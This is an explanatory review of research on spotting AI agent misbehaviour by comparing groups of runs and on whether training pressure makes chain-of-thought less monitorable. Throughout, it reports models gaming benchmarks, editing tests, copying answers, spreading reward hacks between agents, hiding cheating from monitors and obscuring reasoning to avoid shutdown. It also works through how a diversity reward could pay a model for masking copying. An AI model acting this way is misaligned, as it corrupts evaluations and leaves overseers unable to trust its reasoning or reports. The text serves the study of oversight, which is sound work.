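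## Can comparing groups of runs expose misbehaviour that nobody listed?

It can, if one group of runs misbehaves more than another and a person checks whatever stands out. A prompted monitor needs instructions that describe misbehaviour, but group comparison can reveal a trick that nobody thought to list. The best evidence comes from the actions of software agents, with much less on reasoning text.

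### From a log of actions to a map

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, call this approach unsupervised monitoring and describe a tool for it, also named Hodoscope. The tool needs runs from at least two groups, such as several models on one benchmark or one model on two versions of a task. It works in five steps:

1. The tool splits each run into single actions, such as opening a file or running a command.
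2. A language model summarises each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for the likely reason. Its prompt tells it to leave out the names of files, libraries and functions.
3. The tool embeds the summaries and places them as points on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
4. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions cover each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
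5. A person reads actions from the areas where the difference is largest and decides whether they are acceptable.

Step 4 uses the formula

distinctiveness of group g at point p = density of g at p − average density of the other groups at p

Suppose model A opens the answer file in 40% of its handshake runs and models B and C never do. If these shares stand in for densities, the difference between A and the average of the other two is 0.40. An OOD score based on rarity could miss copying this common, but its frequency makes it easier to find by comparing models. If B copies just as often, the difference falls to 0.20, and if all three do, it is zero.

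The tool can also suggest an order for reading a group's actions. It scores each action by multiplying a weight based on its distinctiveness by its distance to the nearest action already chosen, so the reviewer doesn't have to read many near-identical examples.

### A flaw in a benchmark

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes most of the code from a real software project and has an agent rewrite it. The set-up left the project's version history in place, so an agent could find and copy the original code. Nobody had listed this as a problem when Zhong and colleagues compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models and noticed a cluster of version-history commands.

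OpenHands, which ran the evaluations, then removed the history and retested the models. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
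| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

After the repair, MiniMax-M2.5 scored more than 30 percentage points lower and took nearly four times as long, as one would expect of a model that had been copying. The evidence that the other four models copied is weaker. All the scores are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests a test of 16 tasks, so each of these four probably solved only two fewer. Scores could vary by that much between repeated runs, and DeepSeek's model even got faster.

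The tool also revealed two problems that were already known. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, an outdated set-up had let a model called iQuest-Coder-V1 see future fixes in the version history. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions used the relevant command, but they formed a visible cluster. The second problem was on ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass the coding tasks only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's runs on these tasks with its runs on the original, solvable versions. Separate clusters appeared for editing the tests, adding special cases and storing hidden variables to satisfy the tests. In each of the three investigations, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and read at most 12 actions.

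A language-model judge did worse on the SWE-bench exploit. When shown one of the history lookups, Claude Opus 4.6 called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers described the exploit. This single example is weak evidence of how often judges miss such things. But honest programmers read version histories too, and a judge that sees one lookup cannot tell that the model being judged does it unusually often. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* adds that agents could often persuade language-model monitors with a sophisticated excuse.

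### How much reading it saves

Zhong and colleagues measured the effort saved by counting how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case. Fixed rules defined what counted as a case, such as an edit to a test file. The table gives the average position of the first confirmed case over ten random half-samples of the data, with the standard deviation where reported.

| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench (iQuest) |
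|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 |
| Without group comparison | 1 | 62 ± 72 | 4 ± 3 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 ± 8 | 149 ± 107 | 40 ± 30 |
| Without summaries | 3 ± 3 | 8 ± 7 | 31 ± 14 |
| With weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 ± 2 | 2 | 4 ± 1 |
| Poor fit to other groups' clusters | 4 ± 4 | 20 ± 24 | 87 ± 45 |
| Random order | 6 ± 1 | 91 ± 14 | 29 ± 4 |

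Random reading took 6 to 23 times as long to reach a confirmed case. On Commit0, the sixfold difference amounts to only five actions, because 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions exploited the flaw and a random reader would soon find one. On ImpossibleBench, where the rules matched only 1.1% of the actions, the difference was about 87 actions.

These figures apply only if the reviewer already knows which group to examine and recognises misbehaviour on sight. A reviewer with no suspect might have to read the top action for each of the 15 models in Commit0. The computing cost is modest, at about $35 for the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench comparison.

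### Which kinds of variety get in the way?

Removing the group comparison barely mattered on Commit0 or SWE-bench, probably because the misbehaviour already formed a dense cluster within the suspect model's own actions. On ImpossibleBench, removing it moved the first confirmed case from about 4th place to 62nd. The size of this effect is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 72, but the result suggests that the comparison matters most when misbehaviour is a small share of all activity.

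Removing the summaries worsened results most on SWE-bench, where the first case moved from about 3rd to 31st, no better than random. Raw actions contain file and library names, which can separate actions with the same purpose. If an exploit makes up 2% of a model's actions but the raw text scatters it evenly over 20 projects, each cluster contains only 0.1% of the model's actions in the form of that exploit. The summaries group these actions together again.

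This suggests an investigator should remove surface variation before comparing groups. In handshake traces, a summary could reduce "10 × 9 / 2", a full sentence and a bulleted list to the same description, "count every handshake twice, then halve". Summarising would be especially useful for a model whose diversity training had mostly taught it to reword. However, most of the variation that the summaries removed in these tests came from differences between software projects, not from rewordings of one solution. A summary could also hide misbehaviour. If a model copies the answer 45 and adds a derivation for show, the summariser might describe the trace as ordinary halving.

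Summaries would not remove path diversity, and they shouldn't, since the investigator may need to see a change of method. If the baseline model uses the same mix of honest methods as the new one, the mix cancels when the tool subtracts one density from the other. But if only the new model had diversity training, each of its new methods looks distinctive. Suppose it has six honest methods that the old model never used, and it also copies answers. Only one of the seven distinctive areas on the map is then misbehaviour. Because the reading order spreads examples across the map, the reviewer might need only a handful to find it. With hundreds of new methods, the reviewer would have to read many more.

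A better baseline in that case might be the same model on similar tasks that have no answer file. Its honest methods would appear in both groups and largely cancel out, while copying would appear in only one. The ImpossibleBench comparison used this design, with GPT-5 in both groups.

The method in the table's second-to-last row measures how poorly each action fits the other groups' clusters. It did worse than Hodoscope on all three tests, even though the researchers used the correct labels to choose its best settings. They suggest that it cannot distinguish a one-off oddity from a pattern that a group repeats. A model that reasons in varied ways may produce many one-off oddities, so an investigator would do better to look for repeated patterns. However, Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in only one or two runs may not form a cluster.

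### Most differences are harmless

Zhong and colleagues stress that many distinctive patterns are legitimate strategies, so a person judges whether the patterns found with the tool are misbehaviour. Even well-behaved agents have many distinctive patterns. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that ten coding agents could be identified by their problem-solving habits.

Once a reviewer has confirmed a case, describing it to an ordinary monitor can help, but it can also make a strong monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a monitor's prompt and tested it on ImpossibleBench. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.68 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1. But for GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger monitor, the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because the examples drew its attention away from other kinds of cheating.

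### Comparing what models write

Hodoscope's results concern actions, not reasoning text. The nearest study of reasoning is *Your thoughts tell who you are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025). It had a language model read two models' traces for the same question and describe how they differed. The language model then marked these features in other traces, and a simple classifier used the marks to predict which model had written each one. Whenever the classifier was wrong, the language model proposed more features. Across 12 models, the method identified the correct model 80% to 100% of the time when the two being compared differed substantially in size, family or specialisation.

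The differences were ordinary habits. Smaller models were more likely to reason in circles, and a model specialised in code sometimes wrote Python functions to solve mathematics problems. Chen and colleagues did not look for misbehaviour, so the study shows only that comparing groups of traces can produce a written description of how they differ.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) looked for known faults in final answers rather than in reasoning traces. They compared each altered model with its original on 1,000 real user prompts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the comparison correctly reported harmful advice, even though it appeared on only 3.4% of the test prompts. For a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, the comparison found only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers, because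 the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts. Comparing traces would fail in the same way if a model copied answers without writing anything that revealed the copying.

A third study, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used logs of both actions and private reasoning. It trained a model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and compared the model's early games with its later ones. The reward included a small bonus for each message, and the model learned to send duplicates. More surprisingly, it also began to write duplicate diary entries, which were not rewarded.

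Many of the other differences were less useful. The researchers showed people pairs of excerpts and asked which one came from later in training. Descriptions built from fine-grained text features improved their accuracy in 7 of 12 cases, but descriptions that a language model wrote from summaries of whole games improved it in only 1 of 6. Experts had rated both kinds as highly helpful. A reviewer may therefore receive a convincing list of differences that is hard to apply to actual text.

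### Grouping runs by effort

An investigator who doesn't know which runs are suspect can group them by a measurement. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* with TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which relies on the idea that cheating usually takes less work than solving the problem. The researchers cut a trace at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

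Suppose an honest handshake trace yields the right answer only after 80% of the text. The reward is 0 up to that point and 1 afterwards, so the score is 0.2. A model that has read the answer file may be able to give the correct answer, 45, after 10% of the text. Its score would then be 0.9, even if the full trace contains a flawless derivation.

In one test on mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a chain-of-thought monitor. To test whether TRACE could also help find a loophole, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on problems, about a quarter of which began with the correct answer disguised as a problem number. A clustering algorithm split the model's responses into two groups using only their TRACE scores. A language model then compared the groups and identified the leaked answers. The comparison failed when the responses were grouped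 by a chain-of-thought monitor's verdicts instead.

However, the language model's prompt partly described the loophole, saying that the cheating cases typically had hints at the beginning of the question. The researchers had also planted the loophole, and they suggest that subtler ones may need tools such as Hodoscope.

Grouping runs by effort has an advantage when reasoning is diverse, because neither rewording nor an unusual method should affect the score by itself. But a method that reaches 45 in its second line and spends the rest of the trace on checks will score high without cheating. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such overthinking can inflate the score. Strong models could make this worse. If a model can count the handshakes without written working, it can answer early in every honest run, and effort no longer separates the groups.

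### When the whole group cheats

Every comparison of this kind needs some runs that lack the misbehaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how a team of agents can stop producing such runs. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid used programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

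Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which broke the rule in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

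Vaid did not test a monitor, but the rates show how much a comparison between groups depends on the baseline. Each difference in the table is the 94% minus the cheating rate of a possible comparison group. The rates come from different experiments, so the differences are only illustrative.

| Comparison group | Cheating rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates who also saw an accepted cheat | 94% | 0 points |
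| Lone agents told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% | 50 points |
| Lone agents in the basic set-up | 7% | 87 points |
| Teammates who saw only honest work | 4% | 90 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 after seeing an accepted cheat | 0% | 94 points |

A reviewer who compares teammates would find nothing distinctive, because nearly all of them are cheating. They would stand out beside agents working alone, unless one sentence in the instructions had led many of those agents to cheat too. The monitors that Deshpande and colleagues tested had a milder version of this problem when few of the runs in a group were harmless.

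An early comparison has a better chance of exposing misbehaviour. Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the later figure was 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest, so a reviewer could still have found honest groups for comparison. On a second problem, cheating did not spread, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

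Another model may provide a baseline, but it is hard to know in advance which one. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave agents code from a model that had learned to cheat. GPT-5.5 almost never adopted the trick, while Claude Opus 4.7 used it in up to 85% of its submissions. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the model that never cheated was a later Claude model.

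If every group of runs misbehaves equally, there is no clean baseline to compare against, and diverse reasoning would not restore one. In Vaid's first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the programs varied even though the misbehaviour was the same. Commit0 was an easier case because MiniMax-M2.5 exploited the version history more than the other models did. If all 15 models had exploited it equally, subtracting their densities would not have revealed it. An investigator could still have exposed the copying by running the same models again without the history.

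## Does rewarding varied reasoning make the written reasoning less reliable?

Rewarding varied reasoning could make the written reasoning less reliable, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. Reading or comparing traces is useful only if what a model writes reflects what it does. Ordinary RLVR doesn't score the trace, but a diversity bonus does, so training begins to favour some ways of writing over others even when the model solves the problem the same way. Some other rewards applied to reasoning text have taught models to hide misbehaviour. A diversity reward is less likely to do this, since a model can usually vary an honest trace without making it less honest, but some versions could.

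### What the reward acts on

When a bonus depends on the trace z, the reward becomes roughly

total reward = r(x, y) + w × d(z, other traces in the group)

where r checks the answer y to problem x, d scores how much the trace differs from the others, and w sets the size of the bonus. DIVER, DQO and the judge-based rewards of Lee and colleagues are all of this general kind.

A developer could instead reward variety in the final solutions, for instance with a bonus for programs that use different algorithms. The trace would then affect the reward only through the program. This puts less pressure on the trace, but some remains. Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that training on outputs alone can also lead a model to obscure its reasoning, even on tasks it has not seen. The approach also works only when solutions show their method, which the bare answer 45 does not.

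Divergence penalties do act on the words of the trace, keeping them close to what the starting model would have written. If that model usually mentions opening an answer file, the penalty discourages the trained model from leaving this out. But the penalty may also reduce performance. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studies how reasoning text drifts into unusual or apparently nonsensical language. Koller proves that RLVR allows unlimited drift, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts, does not. In the experiments, drift arose when a model had to learn reasoning that the starting model could not produce. Koller also proves that limiting drift limits the expected reward, so a penalty strong enough to keep reasoning readable may reduce performance most on new and difficult tasks.

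The rarity bonus of Gai and colleagues pushes the other way, because it rewards text that the starting model was unlikely to write.

Replay has a different weakness because it rewards imitating the starting model's traces rather than novelty. By the time a stored derivation is replayed, the model may solve the problem in another way. It could then learn to reproduce the old derivation without relying on it, although nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

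A diversity bonus may also be only one of several parts of training that shape the chain of thought. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* notes that many developers of downloadable models do not disclose how much they optimise the chain of thought, and that the developer of MiniMax-M1 openly trained against it. Even developers who don't reward the chain of thought probably shape it heavily when they fine-tune a model on selected examples.

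### When training taught models to leave things out

The best-known warning comes from OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*. *CoT Monitoring* showed that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model's reward hacking in coding tasks by reading its reasoning. The researchers then added a monitor's verdict to the training reward. Light pressure made agents more capable and better behaved, but under heavier pressure they learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in their reasoning.

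Google saw a similar effect by accident in a small training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning, used as a measure of open discussion, fell by 61% over the run. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

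The drop in terminology was a very misleading guide to behaviour. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, from 89 to 80, while silent ones would have quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the incident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

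Training pressure on the written reasoning does not always make it measurably less reliable. OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern.

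OpenAI's monitor and Google's penalty both lowered a model's reward when it mentioned cheating. A diversity bonus does not do this directly, so these results don't establish whether it would make the written reasoning less reliable.

### When honest text and a high reward are incompatible

A 2026 account of when reinforcement learning breaks chain-of-thought monitoring helps to fill the gap. It separates the reward for the output from the reward for the reasoning text, and asks whether text that scores well can also truthfully describe the work that produces a good output. There are three cases:

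- The rewards conflict if no truthful text scores well. A checker may reward cheating while a penalty on the trace discourages any mention of it, so training favours cheating in silence.
- The rewards are orthogonal if some truthful text does score well. A reward for writing in capitals is an example, because a model can still write "I WILL COPY THE ANSWER".
- The rewards are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model do better work, as a reward for sound steps might.

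Researchers tested this account by training models on two tasks, inserting backdoors into code and tracking coin flips. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted and stayed high otherwise. In the coin-flip task, one source of conflict was a length penalty that forced the model to use ambiguous abbreviations. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to learn, so concealment seems to require strong training pressure.

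The account assumes that a model's reasoning is transparent at first and that the model does essential parts of that reasoning in its text. The second assumption is less safe for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which can solve fairly long problems without writing anything down.

The researchers did not study diversity rewards, so what follows is inference. A bonus for textual distance looks orthogonal in most cases. A model that copies the answer 45 from a file can write that it did so in eight different wordings and still earn the bonus. On a problem too hard to solve silently, a bonus for new strategies might be aligned, because the model could not write a correct count of sides and diagonals without doing the count.

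A conflict arises more easily when a judge rewards distinct strategies. Suppose all eight attempts in a group copy the answer, and each gets the 1/√n bonus, where n is the number of attempts in the group that use the same approach. If every trace shows the copying, the judge counts them as one approach and each attempt gets 1/√8, or about 0.35. If the traces instead hide the copying by presenting four different derivations, two of each, every attempt gets 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is double the bonus.

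This depends on how the judge treats a trace that admits to copying. Such a trace could also include a derivation added for show. If the judge sorted these traces by their derivations, admitting to copying would not reduce the bonus. The developer could also withhold the bonus from any attempt if the computer's log shows that it opened the answer file, whether or not the model admitted it.

A model that never cheats could still learn to write misleading reasoning. If it can multiply and halve without writing out the steps, it might always do so and then write whichever derivation is rarest in its group. An investigator comparing the traces would find them correct, readable and varied, but they would have little to do with how the model got its answer. Agreement between them would also be weaker evidence, since one unwritten mistake could affect them all.

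Lee and colleagues found part of this pattern when their models earned a judge's bonus for using more strategies without actually using more. This changed how the reasoning looked to a reader, but it isn't evidence that the models concealed misbehaviour. Conflicting rewards are hard to learn, so a small or capped bonus might not cause concealment.

### Could practice in many styles make a model better at evasion?

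Another concern is that diversity training might teach a model to shape its reasoning in general. CoT controllability is a model's ability to control properties of its chain of thought in ways that reduce monitorability. OpenAI measured it in March 2026 with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain relevant words or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

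Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both lowered scores, and one 7-billion-parameter model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores slightly.

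These tests measure whether a model can follow a user's request, which is only a proxy for whether it could hide something for its own reasons. Not every model scores low, either. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because CoT-Control did not yet exist. Anwar and colleagues cite Google's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed to.

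A November 2026 OpenAI study examined how different stages of a model's development affect monitoring. It used two imperfect proxies for monitorability: controllability, and how much a model can do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can increase controllability. Some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and so does lower perplexity (better prediction of ordinary text before later training). *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

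The November and March results on reinforcement learning do not necessarily conflict. The earlier decline in controllability came from one small model trained on mathematics, and the later study found only that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. The effect may depend on what the training rewards.

Diversity training might raise controllability if the prompts specify how to reason. For example, Huang, Xu and Li had a model try each problem with four listed methods, which is close to practice at shaping its reasoning on request. Rewarding variety among ordinary samples gives the model less of this practice, because it has no instruction to follow and the variety comes mostly from random sampling.

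Using a requested method is also different from leaving something out. A model can openly count sides and diagonals because a prompt asked it to, but to deceive a monitor it would have to copy the answer, leave that out, and write the count anyway. The March study is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI used automated search to find prompts that raised controllability, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction, such as writing without spaces between words. The effects of training might transfer further than those of a prompt, though, because training changes the model itself.

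No published study appears to have tested whether training a model to reason in many styles raises controllability. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a diversity reward, and compare their CoT-Control scores on instructions neither copy was trained on. The traces would need to be similar in length, since longer reasoning lowers the score.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

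Pressure on the reasoning text can also make it more useful to a monitor. The training method of Anwar and colleagues, published in October 2026, aims to increase the mutual information between the output O and the trace Z, for a given prompt X:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

This is the uncertainty about the output before reading the trace, minus what remains afterwards.

A coding model might write an honest program in half its runs and a cheating one in the other half, so the uncertainty about its output is 1 bit. If it has four equally common reasoning paths, the variety of its reasoning is 2 bits. If two of the paths always lead to honest programs and the other two always lead to cheating, a monitor can predict the output from the path, and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If every path leads to both outputs equally often, the path does not help the monitor predict the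 output, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

| Reasoning paths | Variety of paths | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Four, each always leading to one output | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Four, each leading to its usual output 90% of the time | 2 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Four, each leading to both outputs equally often | 2 bits | 0 |
| Two, each always leading to one output | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One, leading to both outputs equally often | 0 | 0 |

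The aim therefore allows varied reasoning and requires some, because a single fixed trace can't be used to tell two outputs apart. But going from two paths to four does not increase the reward, so it neither encourages nor discourages additional honest methods.

Wording could carry the same information as a path. If a model began honest runs with "So" and cheating runs with "Therefore", the mutual information would again be 1 bit, but only a reader who knew the code could use it. The penalty against private codes limits this risk. With it, the training problem is to

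maximise R(information) subject to D(new model, starting model) ≤ ε

where D measures how far the outputs that follow a given trace have changed and ε is the permitted change. The information reward trains only the words of the trace, while the penalty trains only the output. A model with very varied wording might have more material for a private code, so this safeguard could matter more if a developer added a diversity bonus.

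R also focuses on the least informative traces by capping the reward at the 75th percentile within each group of attempts, so traces that are already informative earn no extra reward for becoming more so. In the coding experiment, removing the cap raised the share of remaining cheating that was caught from 37.4% to 47.7%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate from 3.9% to 13.8% and reduced the number of problems solved properly. For a model with many reasoning paths, focusing on the worst traces could prevent a good average from hiding a rare, uninformative path.

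Another experiment used GPT-OSS-120B as a customer-support assistant. The invented documents used to fine-tune the model had taught it to conceal product defects, and then described a monitor that would have it shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The model learned to obscure its reasoning even though the documents contained no examples of how to do so. Anwar and colleagues then applied their training and tested the model on 200 new scenarios. The table covers the responses to scenarios where a product had a defect.

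| Model | Denies the defect | Discloses it | Refuses to answer | Share of denials the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 55.6% | 17.3% | 27.1% | 39.5% |
| Full method | 24.5% | 74.6% | 0.8% | 93.1% |
| Without the focus on the worst traces | 31.1% | 68.5% | 0.5% | 67.7% |
| Without the penalty | 0% | 100% | 0% | – |

By these figures, undetected denials fell from about 34% of responses to under 2% with the full method. Rewarding longer reasoning also reduced denials, but mainly because the model refused far more often, and the monitor caught only 38.8% of the remaining denials. Removing the penalty worked best here, but it led to many more false alarms in the coding experiment.

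The method also restored some of the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B lost when the researchers trained it to reason briefly. On graduate-level science questions, it recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On AIME mathematics problems, it recovered only 23.6%. A reward for length was competitive in this experiment, so the evidence for rewarding information is weaker here than in the customer-support experiment.

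The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose traces they had not deliberately made worse. A monitor read the opening of each trace on a harmful request and predicted whether the response would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 63.8% | 74.6% |
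| StrongREJECT | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 64.5% | 69.8% |

The traces became shorter, so extra length cannot explain these gains. Monitorability barely changed when the researchers removed copies of the final answer from the reasoning, so the gains don't seem to come from the model simply learning to state its answer there.

Anwar and colleagues say the training can work either by making a model reveal what it is doing or by making it replace that behaviour with something else. The coding improvement came mostly from replacement, as the model shifted to traces that it already tended to follow with correct code. Such a shift could reduce the total number of paths by making the cheating ones rarer, without changing the variety of honest methods. The researchers also found that the traces matched what the programs did more closely, so the improvement was not only in behaviour.

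It is not yet clear whether these gains would persist under further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Extending the method to agents that take many steps would take a lot of compute, because it scores each output against other traces for the same prompt. The method also addresses only missing information, not a weak monitor's failure to follow an unfamiliar reasoning method.
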